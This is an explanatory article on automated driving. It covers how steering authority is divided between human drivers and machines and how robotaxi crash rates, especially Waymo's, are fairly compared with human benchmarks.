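# Human or machine at the wheel: judging which drives better and deciding who should hold control

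## What has to be decided, and the ways control can be divided

Automated driving is the use of sensors and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. It ranges from aids that brake briefly in an emergency to taxis with nobody behind the wheel. Many cars now fall in between. In China, systems that steer and control speed while a driver watches the road had reached a penetration rate of 70.5 percent in passenger vehicles by July 2026, according to ministry figures in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Either a human or the machine can drive such a car, at least for a while, so someone has to decide which of them does.

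A driver travelling at 80 km/h on a two-lane road steers left without indicating, and the car begins to cross the centre line. A lane-keeping system detects the unsignalled departure and applies steering torque to bring the car back, while the driver keeps steering left. The front wheels can point in only one direction, so either one command prevails or the car follows a mixture of the two.

Which command should prevail depends on why the car is leaving its lane. If the driver is steering round a ladder that has fallen off a van, the system's correction is a hazard. If the driver is nodding off, the correction may prevent a head-on crash. *Driver-Vehicle Interface Considerations for Lane Keeping Assistance Systems* (2024), from the engineering standards body SAE International, states that such systems address crashes that result from inadvertent departures. But whether a departure is inadvertent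 depends on the driver's intention, which the software can only infer from signs such as a missing turn signal.

### Average skill, the present moment and the right to decide

Even if crash rates favour the machine, and it makes half as many errors as the driver, that does not necessarily mean it should have control in a dispute like this one. People often try to settle such disputes by asking who drives better on average, a question that crash rates can in principle answer.

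A made-up example shows that a machine can drive better on average and still be wrong in many disagreements with the driver. Suppose that over a million decisions the driver gets 100 wrong and the machine 50, and they are never both wrong at once. They then disagree 150 times, and the machine is right in 100 of those cases, or two-thirds. Always favouring the machine would produce 50 errors, while always favouring the driver would produce 100. But the two-thirds is an average, and the share could vary with conditions. The driver might be right in nearly every disagreement in fresh roadworks or when there is mud on a camera, and the machine might be right in nearly every one when a sleepy driver is on a clear motorway. Who is better placed at a given moment is therefore a separate question from who drives better on average, and a rule that could answer it reliably would produce fewer errors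 than always favouring either one.

Even a good answer to that question would not settle who should have the right to decide. Only the driver and the software are there to judge which of them is better placed, and either may be wrong because it has missed something. Engineers or legislators also have to assign the right before any dispute arises, by building it into the vehicle or writing it into law. It is therefore a rule for a whole class of cases, and even a good rule will give the wrong result in some of them. There may also be reasons for granting the right that have little to do with skill, such as who has to answer for the outcome.

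### Ability, control, authority and responsibility

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish between ability, control, authority and responsibility. Ability is having the means to perceive a situation, choose an adequate action and carry it out. Those means include resources such as time, so even a racing driver lacks the ability to avoid a crash with only a fifth of a second's warning. Control is the actual steering, braking and accelerating. Authority is the right to take control or to refuse to give it up. Responsibility means having a duty to see that things go well and being liable to blame if they don't.

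One party can have control while another has higher authority. In an airliner, the first officer may be flying while the captain keeps the right to take over at any moment. It helps to divide authority into the right to drive and the right to change who drives. A machine may steer a car for an hour, for example, while only the human driver has the right to switch the machine on or off.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, strongly discourages loose use of the word "control". One reason is that saying a driver does not have control may wrongly suggest that the human has lost all authority. Using "control" only to mean operating the wheel and pedals avoids this problem.

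The amounts of each should fit together in a particular order:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

No one should have the right to do more of the driving than they are able to do, or be held responsible for more than they have the right to do. The usual mistake breaks both rules by having the machine do all the driving while leaving all the responsibility with a human who can no longer step in effectively.

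A crash in Jiangxi Province in October 2025, described in City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, comes close to this. A Changan car was on an expressway in its assisted mode, and the driver had taken both hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The car failed to detect a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane, and the collision killed a family of three. The official investigation named the driver's over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes. That finding is fair in the sense that a driver who was looking ahead would probably have had time to brake, since a car at 100 km/h covers about 360 metres in 13 seconds.

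In his keynote talk *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), the design researcher Donald Norman argued that over fifty years of studies show that even highly trained people cannot watch a process for long periods with nothing to do and then quickly take effective control. A pilot at altitude may have minutes to work out what has gone wrong, but a driver, by Norman's estimate, has one or two seconds. If he is right, a design that relies on uninterrupted watching gives drivers a responsibility that many ordinary people will at some point be unable to meet, regardless of the instructions in the manual. It is hard to tell from thirteen seconds whether the Jiangxi driver had reached that limit or was simply careless.

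### Route, manoeuvre and second-by-second control

Driving involves three layers of decisions. The strategic layer is the choice of whether, when and where to travel, and by what route. The tactical layer is the choice of manoeuvre, such as overtaking, changing lanes or waiting behind a bus. The operational layer is the second-by-second work of steering, braking and accelerating. SAE International's 2021 edition excludes the strategic layer from the "dynamic driving task" and treats watching for hazards and responding to them as part of both the tactical and operational layers.

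Different parties can control different layers of driving. A driver who follows a satnav lets it choose the route but makes all the other decisions. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses only the destination. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, takes over only speed control within the operational layer. The driver still steers and decides whether to overtake.

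Norman wanted designers to use this deliberately. The human would decide where to go, where to turn and how fast to travel, and the machine would work out how much to steer and brake, so that the person always had something to do and stayed involved in the task. He conceded that many drivers would object to losing final control. A harder problem is that choosing turns and speeds may not keep a person alert to a stalled trailer. In the talk, he presents the idea as a design principle, without testing it in cars.

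The layer also determines how much time there is to settle a disagreement. If a passenger changes the destination, the car can safely take the time to ask for confirmation. A disagreement about whether to overtake may leave several seconds. With the ladder on the road, there may be less than one second, which is too short to negotiate, so the outcome will depend on whatever rule the engineers chose in advance.

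### Five arrangements

Five ways of dividing the work between human and machine matter for cars on public roads. They correspond to SAE's levels, which run from 0 to 5, but not one to one.

| Arrangement | Who steers and brakes | Who must watch the road | Who acts if the machine cannot continue | SAE level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The human alone | Human | Human | Does not arise | 0 |
| The human with a machine that can intervene | Human, except for brief interventions | Human | Human, who is already driving | 0 |
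| The machine with a human supervisor | Machine, in part (Level 1) or wholly (Level 2) | Human | Human, at once | 1 and 2 |
| The machine with a human on call | Machine | Machine | Human, after a takeover request | 3 |
| The machine alone | Machine | Machine | Machine, by stopping safely | 4 and 5 |

A 1980s car with no electronic aids is an example of the human alone. Adding lane keeping or automatic emergency braking moves it to the second row but leaves it at Level 0, because SAE counts only automation that does part of the driving on a sustained basis. A car at the level named "no driving automation" may therefore contain a machine that can act against its driver.

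In the third arrangement, driver assistance, the machine steers and regulates speed while the human watches and corrects, remaining the driver throughout. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's guide to the SAE levels, *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, lists BMW, Ford and Tesla among the makers with Level 2 systems. The Changan in Jiangxi is another example of this arrangement.

At Level 3 the human may stop watching but has to stay available. In SAE's example, a system for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle. It issues a takeover request and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the human then steers round the obstruction. Honda was the first to sell a car of this kind, in 2021, and a Mercedes-Benz system followed in 2023, according to Kommersant. From this level up, engineers use the term "automated driving system" for one that does the whole driving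 task within stated operating conditions (certain roads, speeds and weather) without a person watching the road.

The machine drives almost alone in a driverless taxi, a service Waymo began to offer in 2020. Passengers have no driving duties, and the system must bring the car to a safe stop when it cannot go on. Remote assistants advise the vehicle in situations the software cannot resolve. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, now publishes guidance on how to train and assess these assistants, most recently AVSC (2026). A Level 5 system would drop the limits on operating conditions and work wherever a typical human can drive, but no system had reached that level as of early 2026.

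A single trip can involve several of the levels in the table, because the level depends on which feature is switched on. One car might offer supervised steering on the motorway, on-call driving in a traffic jam and driverless parking at the destination.

### What the SAE levels leave out

SAE International states explicitly in its 2021 edition that the levels are not a ranking, so Level 4 is not inherently better than Level 3. Airport shuttles on fenced tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. The levels do not measure performance either. Manufacturers assign them according to what they intend the human and the system to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify the assignment. Because the levels describe expected roles, a person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still formally the one expected to take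 over when needed. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), still defines roles by what is expected, but rewords the short descriptions to make the human's part clearer. Level 2, for instance, is now described as support "with continual driver supervision necessary".

The larger omission, for deciding who should hold control, is that the levels include no general rule for who wins a conflict between human and machine. The 2021 edition does specify what happens when a human wants to turn off a system that is driving. At Levels 1 to 3 the system disengages immediately, and at Levels 4 and 5 it may delay. Designers of Level 4 and 5 systems may even rule out human takeover altogether to reduce the risk of a crash. In the ladder case, however, the machine corrects a human who is driving, and both editions leave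 momentary interventions of that kind outside the scheme.

Norman had a broader complaint about an earlier set of levels from the US road safety regulator. He thought the levels encouraged engineers to automate whatever they could and leave people the rest, along with the final responsibility. He also cited a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board found that such scales draw attention to the computer and away from its work with the operator. The complaint applies to anyone who treats the levels as a development plan, though SAE could fairly reply that its own document only defines terms and doesn't prescribe a design.

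### Taking turns or steering together

Since the late 1970s engineers have distinguished two ways for a human and a machine to do the same task. In traded control they take turns driving. In shared control they act on the same steering or brakes at the same time. The third and fourth arrangements mostly use traded control, and so does emergency braking, where the machine takes over without the driver's permission. A steering wheel that pushes gently towards the lane centre while the driver holds it is shared control. A car can use both at once, sharing control of the steering and trading control of the speed. A warning light doesn't count as shared control, because only the human operates the controls.

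Under traded control, the human and the machine may each act as if the other were driving, which leaves no one in control. The usual problem under shared control is that the two push against each other, which is annoying, but at least the car is still being steered.

Shared control also turns authority into a quantity. Where software mixes the two commands before they reach the wheels, the simplest rule is a weighted average:

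steering angle = *a* × driver's command + (1 − *a*) × machine's command

If *a* is 0.75, and the driver's steering input is 10 degrees left while the machine's is 2 degrees right, the combined command is 7 degrees left. The driver has full authority when *a* = 1, and the machine does when *a* = 0.

Where the steering wheel is mechanically linked to the road wheels, the driver's and the machine's torques add up, and engineers set the machine's authority by capping the torque it may apply. If the cap is low, only a driver with a firm grip can overpower the machine. This is a rough answer to the problem of the ladder and the nodding driver, since people who are falling asleep seldom grip hard. It does not prevent mistakes by a driver who is alert and gripping the wheel firmly.

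## How to test whether a machine drives better than people

To compare crash rates, a tester divides the machine's crashes by the miles it drove and does the same for human drivers. The tester must first decide which drivers to compare the machine with, which roads and hours to include, and what counts as a crash. Any of these decisions can reverse the result.

### Choosing the human

Whether a machine drives better than people depends on which people it is compared with. The average for a city's drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones, so a sober driver who is watching the road does better than that average. Drivers of new cars have help, such as automatic emergency braking, that drivers of old cars lack. The machine can also be compared with the particular person who would otherwise have driven, who may be a nervous learner or a taxi driver with thirty years'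 experience. *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026), from Virginia Tech, lists choosing an appropriate human among the problems with the common view that a system is safe enough once it is safer than people.

The result can depend heavily on which drivers the machine is compared with, as a made-up example shows. Suppose sober, alert drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles, while impaired and drowsy drivers, who cover 5 percent of the miles, have 30. The average is then 3.4, and a machine with 2.7 has about a fifth fewer crashes than that. But a sober, alert person who lets the machine drive raises the risk of an injury crash by 35 percent, while an impaired one cuts it by 91 percent. A city deciding whether to license a robotaxi fleet can reasonably use the average, since the fleet will replace all sorts of drivers. Someone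 deciding whether to switch the system on tonight needs a figure for drivers in the same condition.

The robotaxi company Waymo compares its cars with all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. It argues on its safety data page that this shows the technology's effect on the status quo, which is what researchers wanted to know about earlier devices such as electronic stability control. A careful driver would most want to see a comparison with sober drivers, but public data provide little basis for one. The police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles that drunk people drove, and public mileage data do not separate those miles from everyone else's.

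Insurance records provide a partial test. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. As *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall. Against drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Waymo's advantage is so large that changing the comparison group makes little difference. But these figures imply that drivers of the newest cars had roughly 14 percent fewer property-damage claims and 20 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall. A system only 10 percent better than the overall average would therefore do worse than the average driver of a new car. Some of the difference between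 the two human groups may come from who buys new cars, but claims data alone cannot show how much.

Robotaxis could also be compared with professional drivers, whom they often replace. Chen and Shladover (2024), cited in the same pricing paper, compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo objects that no public source gives ride-hailing drivers' mileage and crashes across a wide range of outcomes, so outsiders cannot repeat such comparisons for each kind of crash.

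### A simulated attentive driver

Nobody knows how many miles attentive people drive, so Waymo built a simulated attentive driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". The model covers urgent situations in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses the model before letting cars drive without a human behind the wheel. All six authors worked for Waymo.

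The model driver first takes some time to respond. Waymo's researchers fitted that time to data on real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose. It depends on the ramp-up time, the interval between the start and the end of the surprising event, and the relationship is a straight line:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The model driver responds quickly to a car that shoots out of a side street, because the ramp-up is short, and more slowly to one that drifts slowly out of its lane. Lowering the intercept makes the model driver respond faster, which is roughly like picking someone from a higher percentile of the population. Waymo sets a stricter standard for its system in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists by using a lower intercept than it does for conflicts with vehicles.

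Next the simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever ends best, whereas a real driver has to pick one without knowing how it will turn out. Waymo's system passes if, within each group of scenarios, it has no more collisions than the model and no more that are likely to cause serious injury. A simulated collision with a pedestrian counts as serious if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 1.5 percent for a child or 10 percent for an adult.

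This is a demanding standard in one respect, because no such driver exists. Kusano and colleagues point out that everyone looks away from the road at times. In simulated reconstructions of real fatal collisions, the model driver prevented 84 percent of the serious injury risk when responding to somebody else's mistake. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, includes another reference driver, a Japanese model from United Nations rules that brakes in much the same way, and credits NIEON with pioneering the combination of braking and evasive steering. The Waymo test covers only the response to a surprise, so it does not measure whether a good driver would have slowed down before there was anything to respond to.

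### The child in Santa Monica

That gap became a public argument after a collision on 23 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes it from video. A nine-year-old got out of a car queuing near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She crossed quickly between that car and a stopped Chevrolet Suburban, into the path of an empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph. The Waymo braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

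Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) put the speed at contact at under 6 mph. It added that "our peer-reviewed model" showed a fully attentive human driver hitting her at about 14 mph. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so the car would have had more than five times the energy at that speed. The post neither names the company's model nor gives the response time used in it. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, thinks the model is something like NIEON.

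Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the comparison starts too late, though he does not dispute that the car reacted quickly. Children and double-parked cars are normal at school drop-off, so a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risk before any child stepped out. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

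A rough calculation supports the principle. With hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, a person who approaches at 10 mph and takes a full second to react stops in about 5.9 metres. A machine that approaches at 17 mph and reacts in a fifth of a second needs about 5.6. Slowing down by 7 mph beforehand shortens the stopping distance nearly as much as reacting 0.8 seconds faster, but a test that begins when the child appears doesn't measure whether the driver slowed down beforehand.

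It is harder to say whether a careful driver would really have been doing 10 mph on that street. Koopman contrasted his careful driver with a robot that obliviously drives at the speed limit, but he wrote before the NTSB had published its facts. The Waymo was well below the 25 mph limit at that spot, though a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet back. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had used appropriate caution, including whether it had complied with speed limits. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its March account. If Waymo's inputs are right, its figure shows that the car responded faster than an attentive person would have once the girl was visible, but not that it drove better than a careful person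 would have that morning.

### Matching the miles

Simulations can compare single events, but calculating a crash rate requires mileage. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not the miles they drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that a fleet that drives more has more chances to crash, so raw crash counts depend on both how the system drives and how much it is used. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate how often their cars crash per mile.

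The human miles should also be driven in conditions similar to the machine's. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, uses police records and mileage for the same vehicle types, road types and locations as Waymo's. Waymo's current comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, so the results apply only to surface streets.

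Matching the city is not enough, because some districts are far more dangerous than others. Imagine a city where human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. They do a quarter of their driving downtown, so the citywide rate is 3.5. A robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown and has 5 crashes per million miles. Against the citywide figure it looks 43 percent worse than people. The fair benchmark weights each district's human rate by the fleet's own share of miles there:

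benchmark = (0.75 × 8) + (0.25 × 2) = 6.5

On that basis the fleet is 23 percent better. Waymo makes the same correction with small map cells instead of two districts. The correction can be large. In San Francisco, Waymo's early test areas had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch moved the cars into denser districts, the matching human rate was more than 30 percent above the county's, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues.

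Waymo's comparison with human drivers still doesn't account for time of day, because the mileage data it uses are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison is biased against a fleet that drives more at night than people do and in favor of one that drives mostly in daylight. None of Waymo's cities gets appreciable snow either, so outperforming people there isn't evidence that the system would do so in snow.

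### Making the crashes comparable

Human drivers and robotaxi companies report different events. Drivers usually have to tell the police about a crash only if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, depending on the state, and many don't report even those crashes because they want to protect their insurance premiums. Until a 2025 amendment to the Standing General Order, companies had to report almost any damage, including a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police. For crashes with only property damage, Waymo's page gives two figures, 60 percent and 69.7 percent, and cites the same NHTSA research for both.

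One remedy is to raise the human figure to account for unreported crashes. If police records show 2 injury crashes per million miles, and those are 68 percent of the real total, then the real rate is 2 ÷ 0.68, or about 2.9. With this correction, a machine with a rate of 2.5 goes from 25 percent worse than people to 15 percent better. But if the true unreported share in that city were 20 percent, the two would be level. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary between places and that it cannot easily put error bars on the national estimate. This uncertainty is a serious problem when the two rates are close, but matters little when the gap is large. With no correction at all, Waymo's claim of 82 percent fewer injury crashes would shrink to about 74 percent.

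IIHS instead counted only the machine crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It took reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, and was left with 736. It assumed that a crash would have been reported if an airbag went off, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene. Only 22 percent of the crashes met this standard, so comparing all 736 with police records would have made the machines' crash rate look more than four times as high.

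The method requires judgment, and the companies write the reports being judged. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar written standard to the companies' narratives. The model classed 18 percent of the crashes with a deployed airbag as not worth reporting, because the narrative omitted the airbag that the company had recorded elsewhere on the form. Towing was also a poor sign of severity. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 for the other party's vehicle, probably because operators collect any car that cannot resume driving, regardless of damage.

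Empty cars distort injury counts in the machine's favour. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with nobody in it, which left fewer people to be hurt. He found that this accounted for about 42 percent of the difference in severity between automated and human crashes. Fewer injuries are a real benefit to a city, but this part of the difference is not evidence of better driving. Waymo responds that its counts include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, so empty seats do not affect its count of airbag crashes.

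Human and machine crash rates need to be measured in the same unit. In 2022, police in the United States recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

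### The RAVE checklist

Experts from industry, insurance and universities met in Washington in January 2024 to agree on how to do such studies properly. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out the result as fifteen recommendations. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, so the checklist covers what fleets have done on the road, not predictions about them.

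Five recommendations concern the quality of a study. Researchers should use comparable crash and mileage data for the automated system and human drivers, prefer outcomes they can measure directly, and state the uncertainty. They may transform data to compensate for its limits, as the under-reporting correction does. If they cannot remove a bias, they should test how much it affects the result or choose the assumption that makes the automated system look worse. Five more recommendations concern transparency. Researchers should describe the data sources, the make-up of the data, the fleet, each step of the analysis and its limitations in enough detail for someone with the same data to repeat the work.

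The last five concern what researchers may conclude. They should build on earlier research, pose a specific question and limit their conclusions to what the study can answer. They should be wary of using minor crashes to draw conclusions about fatal ones, since the causes often differ. They should also report crashes per mile, because miles per crash mislead. A fleet that goes from 750,000 miles per crash to 1 million has cut its crashes per mile by 25 percent, while one that goes from 250,000 to 500,000 has cut them by half, although both gained 250,000 miles per crash.

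Employees of Waymo, Cruise and the truck developer Torc helped write the checklist, alongside contributors from IIHS, Swiss Re and several universities. That mix makes it harder to dismiss as a company document, though the companies have an interest in how their vehicles are judged. The checklist is a standard for reporting, so a study can follow every item and still not answer the reader's question. For example, it may compare the machine with the average driver, a benchmark that includes drunk drivers, when the reader wants a comparison with sober ones. The checklist addresses fleets at SAE Level 4. Scanlon and colleagues note that Level 3 cars bring further problems, because their owners report the crashes, the automation is on for only part of a trip and a human may step in.

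### How many miles are enough

Deaths matter most and are the hardest outcome to test, because they are so rare. Demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, according to the abstract of *Driving to Safety* (2016), by the American research organisation RAND. Schneier reprints the abstract in *AI vs. Human Drivers*.

The lowest figure comes from a fleet that has killed nobody. If people cause *r* deaths per mile, a fleet that is exactly as dangerous would average *r* × *m* deaths over *m* miles. For rare, independent events, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rm*). To be 95 percent confident that the fleet beats people, that chance has to fall to 5 percent, which happens when *rm* is about 3. So:

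miles needed = 3 ÷ human death rate

RAND used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a target of about 275 million test miles. Scanlon and colleagues report a higher rate for 2024, 1.20, based on 39,345 deaths over 3.3 trillion miles. It takes fewer miles to show that a machine beats a higher death rate, so the target falls to 250 million.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, but the company says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths in its cities.

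The shortcut requires zero deaths, and it fails as soon as one occurs. More deaths then call for a longer record before the same confidence is possible:

| Deaths so far | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed at 1.20 per 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 646 million |

Deaths should count even when the machine was not at fault, because the human death rate also includes people hit by someone else. Even a fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. Analysts should also set the date of the test in advance, because a company free to choose the date could announce its result after a lucky stretch without deaths.

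The national rate is the wrong benchmark. It combines rural highways, freeways and city streets, while a robotaxi may drive only on city streets. Waymo's benchmark for serious injuries is 0.10 crashed vehicles per million miles in Phoenix but 0.39 in San Francisco. If the human death rate on a fleet's streets were half the national one, the fleet would need 500 million death-free miles. The national rate also counts miles differently. When two cars collide and one person dies, it divides that death by the miles of both cars, while a robotaxi company divides it by the miles of its own cars only.

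The test so far applies only when nobody has died, and it checks only whether the machine is better at all. Detecting a modest improvement is much harder. Over a distance in which people would cause 100 deaths, chance alone moves the total by about 10 either way (the square root of 100). A fleet that is 20 percent safer would average 80 deaths, a difference only twice as large as that chance variation. An 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement with 95 percent confidence requires a distance over which people would cause about 144 deaths, or 12 billion miles at the national rate. The required distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement, so detecting a 5 percent improvement would take about 200 billion miles.

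More common outcomes give answers sooner. Waymo's page gives an example in which its fleet had 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, where the human rate would have produced about 117. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. More human data would hardly make the result more precise, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the fleet's small number of crashes. But a 71 percent reduction in airbag crashes does not show that deaths would fall by the same proportion.

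### Old miles and new software

All these calculations treat the fleet as one driver with constant skill. Waymo pools the miles from every software release. It argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' emergency braking systems. Its fleet has also grown so quickly that recent miles make up most of the total.

Pooling miles across software versions is a reasonable way to measure how a fleet has affected road safety so far, but it is weaker evidence about the cars on the road today. Suppose a fleet has gone 250 million miles without a death, but only the last 50 million on its current software. At the national rate, human drivers would average 0.6 deaths over 50 million miles, so a release no safer than they are would still have a 55 percent chance of going that far without one. Years of good driving could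 mask a fault introduced by an update, and early mistakes that have since been corrected could make the current system look worse than it is.

If the count of road miles restarted with each software release, it would never be finished. Waymo instead tests new software before release against its own acceptance criteria, including the comparison with NIEON. Much of the evidence for the newest version therefore comes from the company's simulations and can be confirmed on the road only later, perhaps after another update has replaced that version.

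## What the crash record shows so far

Waymo has by far the longest public record of driving with nobody at the wheel. It claims that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas, which works out to about 183 crashes instead of about 1,024.

### Waymo's results to June 2026

Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, a reduction of 55 crashes. This implies 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Because 3 is a small count, the fleet's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 (the 95 percent range for a Poisson count, the usual model for rare, independent events). If the human figure is exact, the reduction is between 85 and 99 percent.

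The count of three crashes could still rise, because Waymo takes the severity of these injuries from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the report. But even nine crashes would be 84 percent fewer than 58.

The reduction in injury crashes varies a good deal between cities. The rates here are crashed vehicles per million miles:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
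| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Most of the variation comes from the human rate, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's stays between 0.52 and 0.86 everywhere. If the human rate measured only how difficult the streets are, Waymo's cars should have done worse in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, but they did better. San Francisco's dangers may affect people more than machines. The human benchmark there may also be too high.

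The type of crash matters even more than the city. Waymo gives these figures for injury crashes:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
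| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, following another collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersection crashes account for 46 percent of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes they still have, compared with about a sixth of those involving human drivers. This is roughly what one would expect from cars that seldom make the first mistake. A car that never runs a red light and detects cross traffic early can prevent most intersection crashes, but it can do little about a driver who hits it while it waits at the light. It may also be able to do little about head-on collisions. Among crashes that set off an airbag, Waymo's cars had 9 head-on collisions against an expected 13, a difference too small to rule out chance.

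Waymo's reported crash reductions have barely changed as its fleet has grown. At about 170 million miles, it reported 92 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes. At 220 million miles, it reported reductions of 94 and 82 percent (Waymo, 2026). Some of this stability is expected because each release includes all the miles from the one before. More than 60 percent of the miles in the current release, which Waymo (2026) announced in September, were already in the total at 170 million.

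### The insurers' count

IIHS, which US car insurers fund, reached a similar result with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted only automated-vehicle crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any still in dispute. They included doubtful cases, which they classed as "maybe", in the automated vehicles' crash count.

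This left Waymo with 64 reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The federal records don't make clear whether anyone was hurt in another 7 of the 64 crashes. If someone was hurt in all 7, and no one was hurt in the human crashes with unclear records, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 72 percent lower.

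There were no deaths in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 times per 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33 percent chance of driving that far without a fatal crash, so the absence of deaths is very weak evidence that Waymo is safer.

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate there could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. The smaller reduction in San Francisco is harder to dismiss because it is based on 25 crashes, though the plausible range is still 4 to 58 percent below the human rate.

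Waymo's 82 percent and IIHS's 68 percent cover different sets of crashes. Waymo's figure is for injury crashes, for which IIHS found 81 percent. The 68 percent also includes crashes that only damaged property, where Waymo's advantage is smaller. The IIHS data also stop at the end of 2024, and Waymo has driven more than 80 percent of its total distance since then.

The close match on injury crashes is partly luck, because the human benchmarks differ. Only Waymo's includes a correction for unreported injury crashes. Undoing that correction makes the two comparable:

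| Area | Waymo's human benchmark without the correction | IIHS's human rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

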